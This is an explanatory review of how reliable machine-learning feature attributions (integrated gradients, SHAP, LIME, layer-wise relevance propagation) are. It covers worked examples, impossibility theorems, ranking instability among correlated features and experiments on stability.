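# How reliable feature attributions are, and whether explaining an explanation helps

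## What feature attributions are and what could make them unreliable

Feature attribution methods aim to explain individual outputs of a trained machine learning model. Such a model is a function f whose internal numbers, called parameters, were fitted to data during training. Given an input x, it returns an output f(x), such as the probability that a photograph shows a cat or the premium for an insurance policy. The parts of the input are called features, such as the pixels in a photograph, the words or word fragments (tokens) in a text, or the columns in a table. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to one particular output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture.

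Feature attributions are post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. They are hardly necessary for a linear model, where each feature contributes its value times a fixed weight. Contributions are not so easy to read from a neural network, which passes the input through many layers of simple non-linear units. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which traces an output to training examples, and from component attribution, which traces it to internal parts such as neurons.

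Attribution methods have found real faults in models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. The attribution for one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attribution scores in a chemistry network although their neighbours differed, and traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture. In both cases people could confirm the fault by other means. When they can't, they have to rely on the scores being right, and "right" needs a careful definition.

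### Baselines and completeness

A feature's contribution is always measured relative to something. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Most attribution methods therefore need a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For images it is often an all-black picture, and for text it may be a list of zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. Black pixels can carry information too, so an all-black picture may not represent absence. For language models, Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes also list padding tokens, mask tokens, average word representations and random text as possible baselines, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

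Once there is a baseline, there is a definite amount to share out: f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output under examination and the output at the baseline. An attribution satisfies completeness if its scores add up to exactly that amount:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i and d is the number of features. This property is also called efficiency or local accuracy. It lets readers interpret a score in the units of the output, so a score of 30 for "age" in a model that predicts premiums means 30 currency units of the premium. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property clearly desirable when the output's numerical value matters, and not only which label ranks first.

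Completeness is still a weak constraint, because it is one equation in d unknowns. Any division of the total satisfies it, including one that assigns the whole total to a feature the model ignores. Every method therefore needs further rules, and these differ between methods.

### How the standard methods work

The cheapest method uses the gradient. The gradient of f with respect to feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when one nudges that feature and holds the others still. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value:

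φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, this gives exactly weight times value. For other models it can be badly wrong, because the slope at one point may not reflect how the output reached its value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, which only x could have produced, but the score is zero because the slope is zero.

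Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes the slope along the whole way from the baseline to the input. One moves in a straight line from x′ to x, records the gradient at every point, averages, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the slopes accumulated along a path add up to the total change between its ends. This holds for any smooth path, but different paths divide the total differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with identical roles and identical values. Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a black pixel measured against a black baseline scores zero, no matter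 how much the model depends on it being black.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way of dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. In machine learning the features are the players, and v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Add the features one at a time in some order and note how much the output changes when each arrives. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders, or in a formula, with the sum running over every set S that leaves out feature i:

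φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies completeness, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never changes the value, and makes a player's share in a sum of two games equal the sum of its shares in each. The theorem takes v as given, but most models cannot run with features missing, so somebody has to decide what a model's output "with only these features" is.

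Exact calculation also requires v for all 2^d subsets, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as generally infeasible above about 20 features. In practice, people compute an estimate, most often SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S. To estimate the scores, they sample subsets, run the model on each with the missing features filled in, and fit a weighted linear regression to the results. Filling in usually means drawing the missing values as if they were independent of the known ones, but they seldom are in real data.

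LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method behind the newsgroup example, also fits a linear model. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. To explain how a text was classified, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model with a small fixed number of words to these outputs, and the coefficients of those words are their scores. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. The user has to set how quickly the weight falls off with distance and how many words to keep. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model calls every sepia-toned picture "retro", no list of present and absent patches will explain why.

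Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's original weighting, which its designers chose by judgement, does not give Shapley values, but a different weighting does. They also proposed treating any explanation as a simple model that approximates the complicated one it explains.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation, a method developed for image classifiers that works backwards through the network. It starts with the output and divides it among the units of the second-to-last layer, in proportion to how much each contributed to it. Each of those units divides its share among the units below it in the same way, until the whole amount reaches the pixels. The total stays constant from layer to layer.

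Bach and colleagues also noted that conservation does not determine which attribution to choose or ensure that it is meaningful. Their counterexample is a rule that conserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the classification. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that return the same output for every input but get different scores from layer-wise relevance propagation. This is a defect if attributions are supposed to reflect what a model computes and not how it is implemented. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values do not have this defect.

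### One function, three answers

A function small enough for pencil and paper shows how far apart the methods can be. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use

f(x) = x₁ + x₁·x₂²

to compare explanation methods. Take the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3. The output is 2 + 2·9 = 20, and with zeros as the baseline the output there is 0, so there are 20 units to share out. Two of them come from x₁ alone. The other 18 come from the product x₁·x₂², which vanishes as soon as either feature is zero. Such a joint part is an interaction.

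For gradient times input, the slopes at the input are

- ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + x₂² = 1 + 9 = 10, and 2 · 10 = 20
- ∂f/∂x₂ = 2·x₁·x₂ = 2·2·3 = 12, and 3 · 12 = 36

The scores are (20, 36). They add up to 56, nearly three times the total to be attributed, because the method counts the full interaction once for x₁ and twice for x₂.

For integrated gradients, the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) consists of the points (2α, 3α). Along it,

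- ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + (3α)² = 1 + 9α², whose average over α from 0 to 1 is 1 + 3 = 4, and 2 · 4 = 8
- ∂f/∂x₂ = 2·(2α)·(3α) = 12α², whose average is 4, and 3 · 4 = 12

The scores are (8, 12), which add up to 20. Computers approximate the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking the total. In this example, measuring the gradient at the far end of each step gives a total of about 21.4 with 20 steps and 20.1 with 300.

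Calculating the Shapley values requires the output for each set of features, with the remaining features set to zero. The output is 0 with neither feature present, 2 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone, and 20 with both. The two features can be added in two orders.

- If x₁ arrives first, it adds 2, and x₂ then adds 18.
- If x₂ arrives first, it adds 0, and x₁ then adds 20.

The average for x₁ is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 and for x₂ it is (18 + 0)/2 = 9.

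| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both account for the 20 units exactly, and they rank the two features in opposite orders. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Both give x₁ the 2 units that are its own, and they differ over the 18. Integrated gradients divides these 6 to 12, because x₁ enters the product once and x₂ enters it squared. The Shapley value divides them 9 to 9, because the product needs both factors equally. (One can go on to ask how much x₂ adds to the score of x₁, which is where attributing an attribution begins.)

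Sundararajan and colleagues give another example of attribution methods disagreeing, using the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). Their own method gives all the credit to x₁, which determines the output because it is the smaller number, while the Shapley approach gives each feature half. They wrote that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

The baseline matters as much as the method. If we measure the same output of 20 against the baseline (2, 0), the amount to share falls to 18, and both methods give all of it to x₂ because x₁ no longer differs from its reference value. The meaning of "absent" matters too. If x₂ was always one and a half times x₁ in the data, then x₁ = 2 implies x₂ = 3, so either feature alone fixes the output at 20, and SHAP values in Lundberg and Lee's original definition are equal. Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like these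 that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that "the Shapley value" of a feature is not a definite quantity unless the researcher says how v treats absent features.

### Five different complaints

People who call attributions unreliable may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Terms also vary between papers. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability and a third calls fidelity.

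One complaint is that the scores change a good deal when the input, the random seed or the training run changes a little. This is easy to test by computing the attribution again and comparing the scores. With LIME, even the same input and the same model can give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) names the random sampling of neighbouring inputs as one source of the uncertainty. The result is harder to interpret, because an explanation ought to change if the model's behaviour changes sharply near the input. Instability counts against an attribution when the scores change more than the model's behaviour does. Stability alone is weak evidence of reliability, since a program that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

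A more serious charge is that the scores are unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresent how the model behaves on the input in question. Testing this requires something to compare the scores with. Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the attribution identifies it. They can also remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the output falls. One objection to the removal test is that a picture with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the output might fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. But axioms can only rule methods out, and in the worked example two methods with strong axiomatic support give opposite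 rankings.

A heatmap can look sensible without being faithful to the model. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the scores were concentrated on spots that seemed to be lesions. This is reassuring, but a method could highlight lesions while the network relied on something else in the picture. An explanation can also look absurd because the model itself is flawed, as with the newsgroup classifier.

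The claim that attribution methods contradict each other comes from running several of them on the same prediction and comparing the scores or rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that this comparison reveals something about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a definition of an absent feature and all other settings; otherwise the disagreement reflects the settings. This seems logically right, and the table above is an example. It is less reassuring to someone who asks which feature mattered most and gets two answers, with no guidance on which assumptions fit the question. Each answer may still correctly report the quantity its method measures, but the disagreement shows that "the most important feature" was not well defined.

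Attributions may also be open to manipulation, which matters most when whoever supplies the explanation has an interest in what it shows. Sarpong and Commey describe two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker alters an image so slightly that the prediction hardly changes, but the heatmap changes a great deal. In the second, a company could train a model that discriminates against a group of real applicants but shows no bias on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanation hides the discrimination. A successful attack proves that deception is possible under the attacker's conditions, but it doesn't measure how often attributions mislead when nobody is manipulating them. An auditor and a developer debugging her own model therefore have reason to weigh the same attack very differently.

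Lastly, an attribution may not help the person who reads it. Finding out requires experiments that measure whether people do a task better with the scores than without them. Subhash and colleagues distinguish this test from anything that can be calculated from the explanation itself. What readers need also depends on the task. A loan applicant needs a short list without false entries, because acting on a wrong one wastes effort, whereas a scientist looking for leads may accept false entries if the list misses little. Ribeiro and colleagues add that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight.

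An attribution can thus be stable and faithful but still hard to understand. This raises the second question of whether anyone can explain the attribution itself. If so, the further explanation might give better grounds for trusting the attribution, or it might only need explaining too.

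## What has been proved about the limits of attributions

Attributions divide a total among features, but people usually also want to learn from them what the model would output on other inputs. A loan applicant who sees a high score for income wants to know whether earning more would change the decision. A doctor who sees a high score for blood pressure wants to know what the model would predict if the pressure fell. Mathematicians have proved that such questions often cannot be answered from a list of scores. They have also proved that "which feature matters most?" can lack a stable answer when features resemble each other.

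### One score, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing when used to answer questions about a model's behaviour. Their result covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

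An example with one feature is enough to show why. The input is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the two functions to compare are f(x) = x² and g(x) = 3x − 2x².

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.88 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Both functions therefore get a score of 1, although f rises as x passes 1 and g falls. Any fixed rule that uses only the score to judge whether a slightly larger x would raise the output gives the same answer for both functions, so it is wrong about one of them. Randomizing the rule doesn't help. If it answers "rises" with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who had never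 seen the score.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model is the sum of ten one-feature functions, each either f or g, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such models. At the input where every feature is 1, they cover every combination of rising and falling features, yet integrated gradients and SHAP, with zeros as the baseline, give every feature a score of 1 in all of them. In the general proof, one similarly chooses any behaviour near the input, then reshapes the function elsewhere until the scores take the desired values. A class of models is rich enough if it allows this reshaping.

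Despite the theorem, a complete method's score of 1 is still the correct amount by which the output rose between the baseline and the input, for both f and g. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient. The gradient is 2 for f and −1 for g, which answers the question, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept gradients for questions about very small changes. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In the example, one extra run at x = 1.1 is enough.

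This advice is good for a bank or a developer but less useful to the loan applicant, who has the scores but can't run the model. Following it also takes a lot of computation when the question is about many features changing together.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result. Their theory doesn't rule out that training gives real models some structure that makes the scores more useful, so they tested trained networks.

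### When an explanation excludes nothing

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some behaviour. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

Their definition starts from a recipient who knows only that the model f belongs to some class of functions.

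- The prediction f(x₀) narrows the class to the functions that give this output at the input x₀. Call these the candidates.
- The explanation narrows it further, to the candidates that would also receive this explanation at x₀. Call these the survivors.
- Now draw n other inputs at random from the data. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, some candidate produces a pattern of outputs on them that no survivor can produce.

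If the explanation is uninformative, every pattern of outputs that was possible before it arrived is still possible afterwards.

This requirement is weak, because an explanation meets it if it restricts the model's behaviour in even a tiny region around x₀, as long as the data fall there with positive probability. It is still stricter than faithfulness, because a program that repeats the prediction as its explanation is perfectly faithful to the model but uninformative.

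Gradients are informative when the recipient knows that the model is linear, because the output and the gradient at one point then determine the whole function. But Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative about linear functions with ripples, however small the ripples are. For example, the function x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope, 1 + 10·cos(10,000x), varies between −9 and 11.

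The proof is a patching argument. For any candidate g and any finite sample of inputs other than x₀, there is a ball around x₀ that contains none of the sample. We replace g with f near the centre of the ball and join the two smoothly before the edge. The patched function has f's output and gradient at x₀, and g's outputs on the entire sample. This works for every candidate, so knowing the gradient at x₀ does not rule out any candidate's outputs on the sample.

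SHAP runs the model on inputs far from x₀, but these inputs occupy only a thin part of the space. The common version, interventional SHAP, fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Because the known features keep their values, its scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one value with x₀. A decision tree divides the space into boxes and gives one output per box. If its depth is unlimited, a tree can put each sampled input in a tiny box containing no input that shares a value with x₀, assign any output there, and offset the effect on the average somewhere else. The SHAP scores then stay the same whatever the outputs at the sampled inputs are. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K boxes, so once the sampled inputs have used them up, this is no longer possible and SHAP becomes informative.

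Günther and colleagues find the same pattern in anchors and counterfactuals, two types of explanation that are not attributions. An anchor is a rule such as "applicants with these characteristics are refused", with a stated precision that may be below 100%. A counterfactual is a nearby input that gets a different label.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slopes | Functions with a limit on their slopes and on how fast the slopes change |
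| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of unlimited depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth and continuous functions, if a closer one may exist | Trees of limited depth, or all of these functions if no closer one exists |

The closest counterfactual is informative because every input closer to x₀ has the same label as x₀. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

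The SHAP result also holds for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP values have their clearest meaning. In these models, each score is exactly the feature's own term minus that term's average. The scores are correct, but they don't rule out any behavior at other inputs, because each term could jump to a different value right next to x₀.

Related features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple functions. Suppose a model has two features and is constant on each cell of a fixed grid. SHAP is informative about such functions if the data fill the whole square, but if the two features are always equal, so that all the data lie on the diagonal, it is uninformative about them when their average output is known to be zero. The scores then depend partly on outputs off the diagonal, where there are no data, and one can change those outputs to produce any scores.

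Collecting more explanations doesn't make any of these methods informative. Günther and colleagues prove that a method that is uninformative in this way with one explanation remains so with any finite number. The result is surprising because people often average SHAP values over a dataset to learn about a model as a whole. It also shows the main weakness of the framework, which counts only what the recipient can exclude with certainty. A thousand gradients that all point the same way don't exclude a function that behaves wildly in between, but most people would reasonably consider such a function unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work. Even if those arguments succeed, the belief that wild functions are unlikely will have to come from knowledge of how such models are trained rather than from the explanations.

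The positive results are also weaker than they may seem. For trees of depth 20, the proof guarantees that SHAP will exclude anything only if the sample has around a million inputs. Günther and colleagues limit their claims to tabular data and call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

### Supplying the missing information

If explanations fail because the recipient knows too little about the model, the provider could supply the missing knowledge. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), much the same group, propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that every explanation come with a card describing how the model behaves near the input being explained and which conclusions a reader may draw.

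For SHAP, the first thing to establish is local stability. The provider names a region U around x₀ and a tolerance εⱼ for each feature j, such that

|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ for every input x in U

By completeness, if no SHAP value changes by more than its tolerance, the output can't change by more than ε₁ + … + ε_d. With four features and tolerances of 0.05, the predicted probability throughout the region stays within 0.2 of the prediction for the patient. SHAP values with such a guarantee are provably informative if the tolerances are small enough and the data fall in U with positive probability.

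Most of the information here comes from the guarantee that the output stays within 0.2 throughout U, which a provider could state without mentioning SHAP.

Stable scores can still mislead readers about how a prediction would change if a feature changed. In one example, a doctor uses a model that predicts chronic heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. Across the dataset, the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients and reach about zero at 53. The doctor could wrongly conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. The plotted SHAP values for age can rise even when the prediction for the patient falls as age alone increases, because the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with the patient's age, and the plot for age leaves them out.

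The doctor's inference is valid if the model is additive, meaning a sum of functions that each use one feature. Few useful models are additive everywhere, but many may be nearly additive in a small region, and we can use SHAP values to measure how nearly. If, within the region, the part of each SHAP value that its own feature doesn't explain has a variance of at most ε, then some additive model approximates f there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1.

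The card also includes a more direct check, which varies the age of each of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and plots the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. A narrow band between the two supports the doctor's reading, and a wide band rules it out. This check runs the model on altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and answers the doctor's question better than the attribution does. Günther and colleagues (2026) want the card to show when a model has no valid reading, and they don't promise one for every model.

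The proposal makes the provider, rather than the reader, responsible for interpretation. The paper argues that this could help providers meet the EU AI Act's requirement that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. But the reader must also trust the provider to report the region and the tolerances honestly, which an auditor would want to check.

### Two thermometers and no fixed ranking

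The theorems so far concern explanations of a single model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens when the same training procedure could have produced several. They study rankings of features by overall importance, for instance by the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset, when some features are collinear, which here means strongly correlated. (They summarise Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

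Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and a shop uses their readings to predict ice cream sales. Model A doubles the first reading and ignores the second, while model B doubles the second and ignores the first. The models make practically identical predictions, so they are equally accurate. On a day when both readings are 10 degrees above average, interventional SHAP gives the two thermometers scores of (20, 0) for model A and (0, 20) for model B.

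Caraker and colleagues would like a ranking to be

- faithful, so that it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do
- stable, so that it is the same for every model the training procedure could produce
- complete, so that it decides every pair without ties, which has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total.

No ranking of the thermometers can be complete, stable and faithful at once. A complete ranking has to put one of them on top, say the first. If the ranking is stable, it also puts the first on top for model B. But a ranking faithful to model B has to put the second on top, so this one isn't faithful.

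The proof was checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. Its only premise is that for any two features in a correlated group, some models rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. This is called the Rashomon property, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

The proof takes only four lines, so how interesting the result is depends on how often its premise holds. Caraker and colleagues support the premise with a symmetry argument. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the class of models treats the features alike, then for every model there is an equally accurate one with the two features swapped, which ranks them in the opposite order. If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, each order comes up half the time.

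But real features are seldom perfectly interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't make them so. In one of the paper's tests, one feature had three times the effect of the other, and their ranking didn't flip at any level of correlation. The subtitle's claim that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity" is therefore broader than what the theorem proves.

The type of model affects how unequal the scores of two correlated features become. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Whichever of the two features enters first takes most of the signal they share. Under idealised assumptions, the ratio between their scores is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3. Counts of how often trees of various depths used each feature gave ratios of 1.3 to 2.5, and the paper describes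 the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature of the pair and drop the other, so the ratio is infinite. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

### Ways out of the ranking theorem

Caraker and colleagues list three ways to avoid the problem with a single model: uncorrelated features, a deterministic procedure that yields only one model, or a procedure with a built-in preference among features. Fixing the random seed makes the ranking reproducible, but the ranking still depends on chance. A built-in preference is more defensible if there is a reason for it, such as one thermometer being better calibrated than another.

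The paper's main recommendation is to allow ties. Its procedure, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages their importance scores. With equal numbers of A and B models, both thermometers get a score of 10. Any imbalance breaks the exact tie. For example, 13 A models and 12 B models give averages of 10.4 and 9.6. The paper therefore uses a statistical test to decide when a difference is too small to count.

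When one feature really is more important on average, they calculate how many models it takes to get the order right with 95% probability:

M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between the two features' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. A difference of 0.15σ requires about 120 models.

Averaging also hides what an individual model relies on, because the tie describes what models trained on these data tend to rely on. An engineer who maintains model A needs to know that it will keep working if the second thermometer breaks, but the averaged scores don't show this. Caraker and colleagues say the average has zero unfaithfulness, but their measure counts only wrong orderings, not missing ones. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability.

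Their lending example shows why the choice of question matters. A US lender that refuses credit has to state its principal reasons. If income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, retraining the model with another seed can change the stated reason from one to the other. Each notice may be accurate about its own model. But a borrower who takes the notice as advice about her finances would be better served by a tie between the two reasons, because the seed determined which one she was given.

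Another approach is to change what "absent" means. Conditional SHAP, which follows Lundberg and Lee's original definition, estimates a missing reading from the known ones. If the first thermometer's reading is missing, the second supplies nearly the same information. For normally distributed readings with equal spread and a correlation of 0.99, model A's scores become 10.1 and 9.9, and model B's become 9.9 and 10.1. The models still rank the thermometers in opposite orders, so the theorem still holds, but the difference shrinks from 20 to 0.2. Someone who sees only the rankings will think that the models disagree, because rankings don't show that the scores are nearly tied.

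Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when the two features have equal causal effects and symmetrical causal roles. It is harder to draw conclusions from their experiments on unequal effects. The SHAP software setting they used doesn't exactly implement the conditional version, as they acknowledge. Their figures also conflict. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, rankings flip 48% of the time in one set of results and never in another.

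### Whether the theorems apply to a trained model

A defender of attributions can reply that these are worst-case results. A method that fails for some function in a rich class may still work for a particular trained model, because training may favour well-behaved functions.

The reply is strongest against the informativeness theorems, whose proofs depend on rapid ripples or tiny boxes placed exactly where they make attributions fail. It is weaker against Bilodeau and colleagues' result, because functions as simple as x² and 3x − 2x² can get the same score while behaving in opposite ways. It hardly applies to the ranking theorem, which requires only two ordinary models that rely on different copies of the same information. How often equally accurate models disagree in practice has to be measured.

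The reply has a limit even for informativeness. Günther and colleagues (2025) show a random forest, a standard model for tabular data, whose decision boundary is so ragged that a counterfactual stops working if the input moves a small step away from it. A recipient who sees only the explanation can't tell whether the model is this ragged or smooth. Knowing that it is smooth would make the explanation much more useful, but the recipient has to learn that from another source.

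The authors still accept attributions as heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where a wrong lead does little harm. The newsgroup classifier is one such case, because people could check the lead against the training data. They object to high-risk uses, where someone relies on the explanation without such a check.

### What a score is supposed to mean

Even if a model is simple and the training procedure always produces the same one, a reader still needs to know what the scores mean. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that for many attribution methods nobody has settled this. They regard an explanation as a statistic, a small summary of a complicated object. Just as a mean summarises a dataset, a list of SHAP values summarises a function near one input. They say a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises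 an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear.

There is no way to prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. One is that different definitions converge. In the 1930s, several mathematicians tried to define what it means for a function to be computable, and their very different definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they had all captured the same concept. Attribution methods are all meant to formalise "which features are important for the prediction?", but they give different answers. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all be formalising the same concept.

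The other argument is derivation, which means listing the properties any formalisation should have and showing that only one formula has them all. Shapley's uniqueness theorem has this form, but it doesn't settle how to interpret SHAP, because it doesn't define what it means for a feature to be "absent". For the thermometers, one definition gives model A scores of 20 and 0, another gives 10.1 and 9.9, and both pairs are Shapley values. The first pair is suited to finding out which sensor the model reads, and the second to finding out which readings carry information about the prediction. "Important" can refer to either, and it can also describe a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model cancel out noise in another feature.

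Disagreement between methods arguably doesn't show that they are meaningless, since each has an exact mathematical definition. But the quantities they measure correspond to something a doctor or an applicant wants to know only in some cases. For example, in an additive model, the SHAP value of age is how much age contributes compared with its average contribution, whatever the other features are.

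A clear interpretation doesn't make an explanation informative either. Bordt and colleagues cite counterfactuals as clearly interpretable because they describe what would have to change to get a different prediction. But counterfactuals are among the explanations that Günther and colleagues (2025) prove uninformative about complex models, unless they are the closest possible. The applicant knows exactly what the counterfactual means, but can't infer from it what happens if her savings end up slightly above the suggested amount.

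Bordt and colleagues compare this situation with the history of the p-value. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Scientists often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but statisticians can correct them because the p-value has an agreed definition. It is harder to correct someone who misreads an attribution as a forecast of what happens when a feature changes, because researchers often don't specify the correct interpretation.

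## Experiments on whether attributions stay stable

The theorems don't establish how much attributions change for the models people train in practice. Researchers have measured this by changing the input slightly, by running the same explainer again, and by replacing the model's weights. Measuring the change is fairly easy, but it is harder to say how much the scores should have changed.

### Small changes to the input

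Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that later studies adopted. Write E(x) for the list of scores at input x. One searches the neighbourhood of x for the input z that makes this ratio as large as possible:

‖E(x) − E(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖

The double bars stand for ordinary distance, so the ratio is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input. No value is good or bad in itself, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the ratio only to compare methods.

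LIME and SHAP scores for a linear classifier hardly differed between neighbouring inputs, but those for a small neural network differed considerably. On images of handwritten digits, slight noise changed the scores of every method tested, and LIME's most of all. Another experiment searched near a photograph of a bull mastiff for the image whose explanation changed most. The altered photograph looked the same to the eye and the network gave it almost the same probability, 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the gradient heatmap was remarkably different.

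LIME and SHAP were less stable than the gradient methods. Because they are slow, the search for their worst neighbour was limited to 40 evaluations, compared with 200 for the others. That can't explain the result, because a shorter search finds smaller maxima, which makes a method look more stable. Random sampling may explain some of it. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.05, and the search compares inputs that are 0.01 apart, the ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input is about 5 even if the model behaves identically at both inputs.

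Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and shifted each pixel at random, up or down, by 8 brightness levels. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were the same before and after. This held whether the scores came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, a refinement of layer-wise relevance propagation. Deliberately chosen changes to the pixels altered the scores far more than random ones did.

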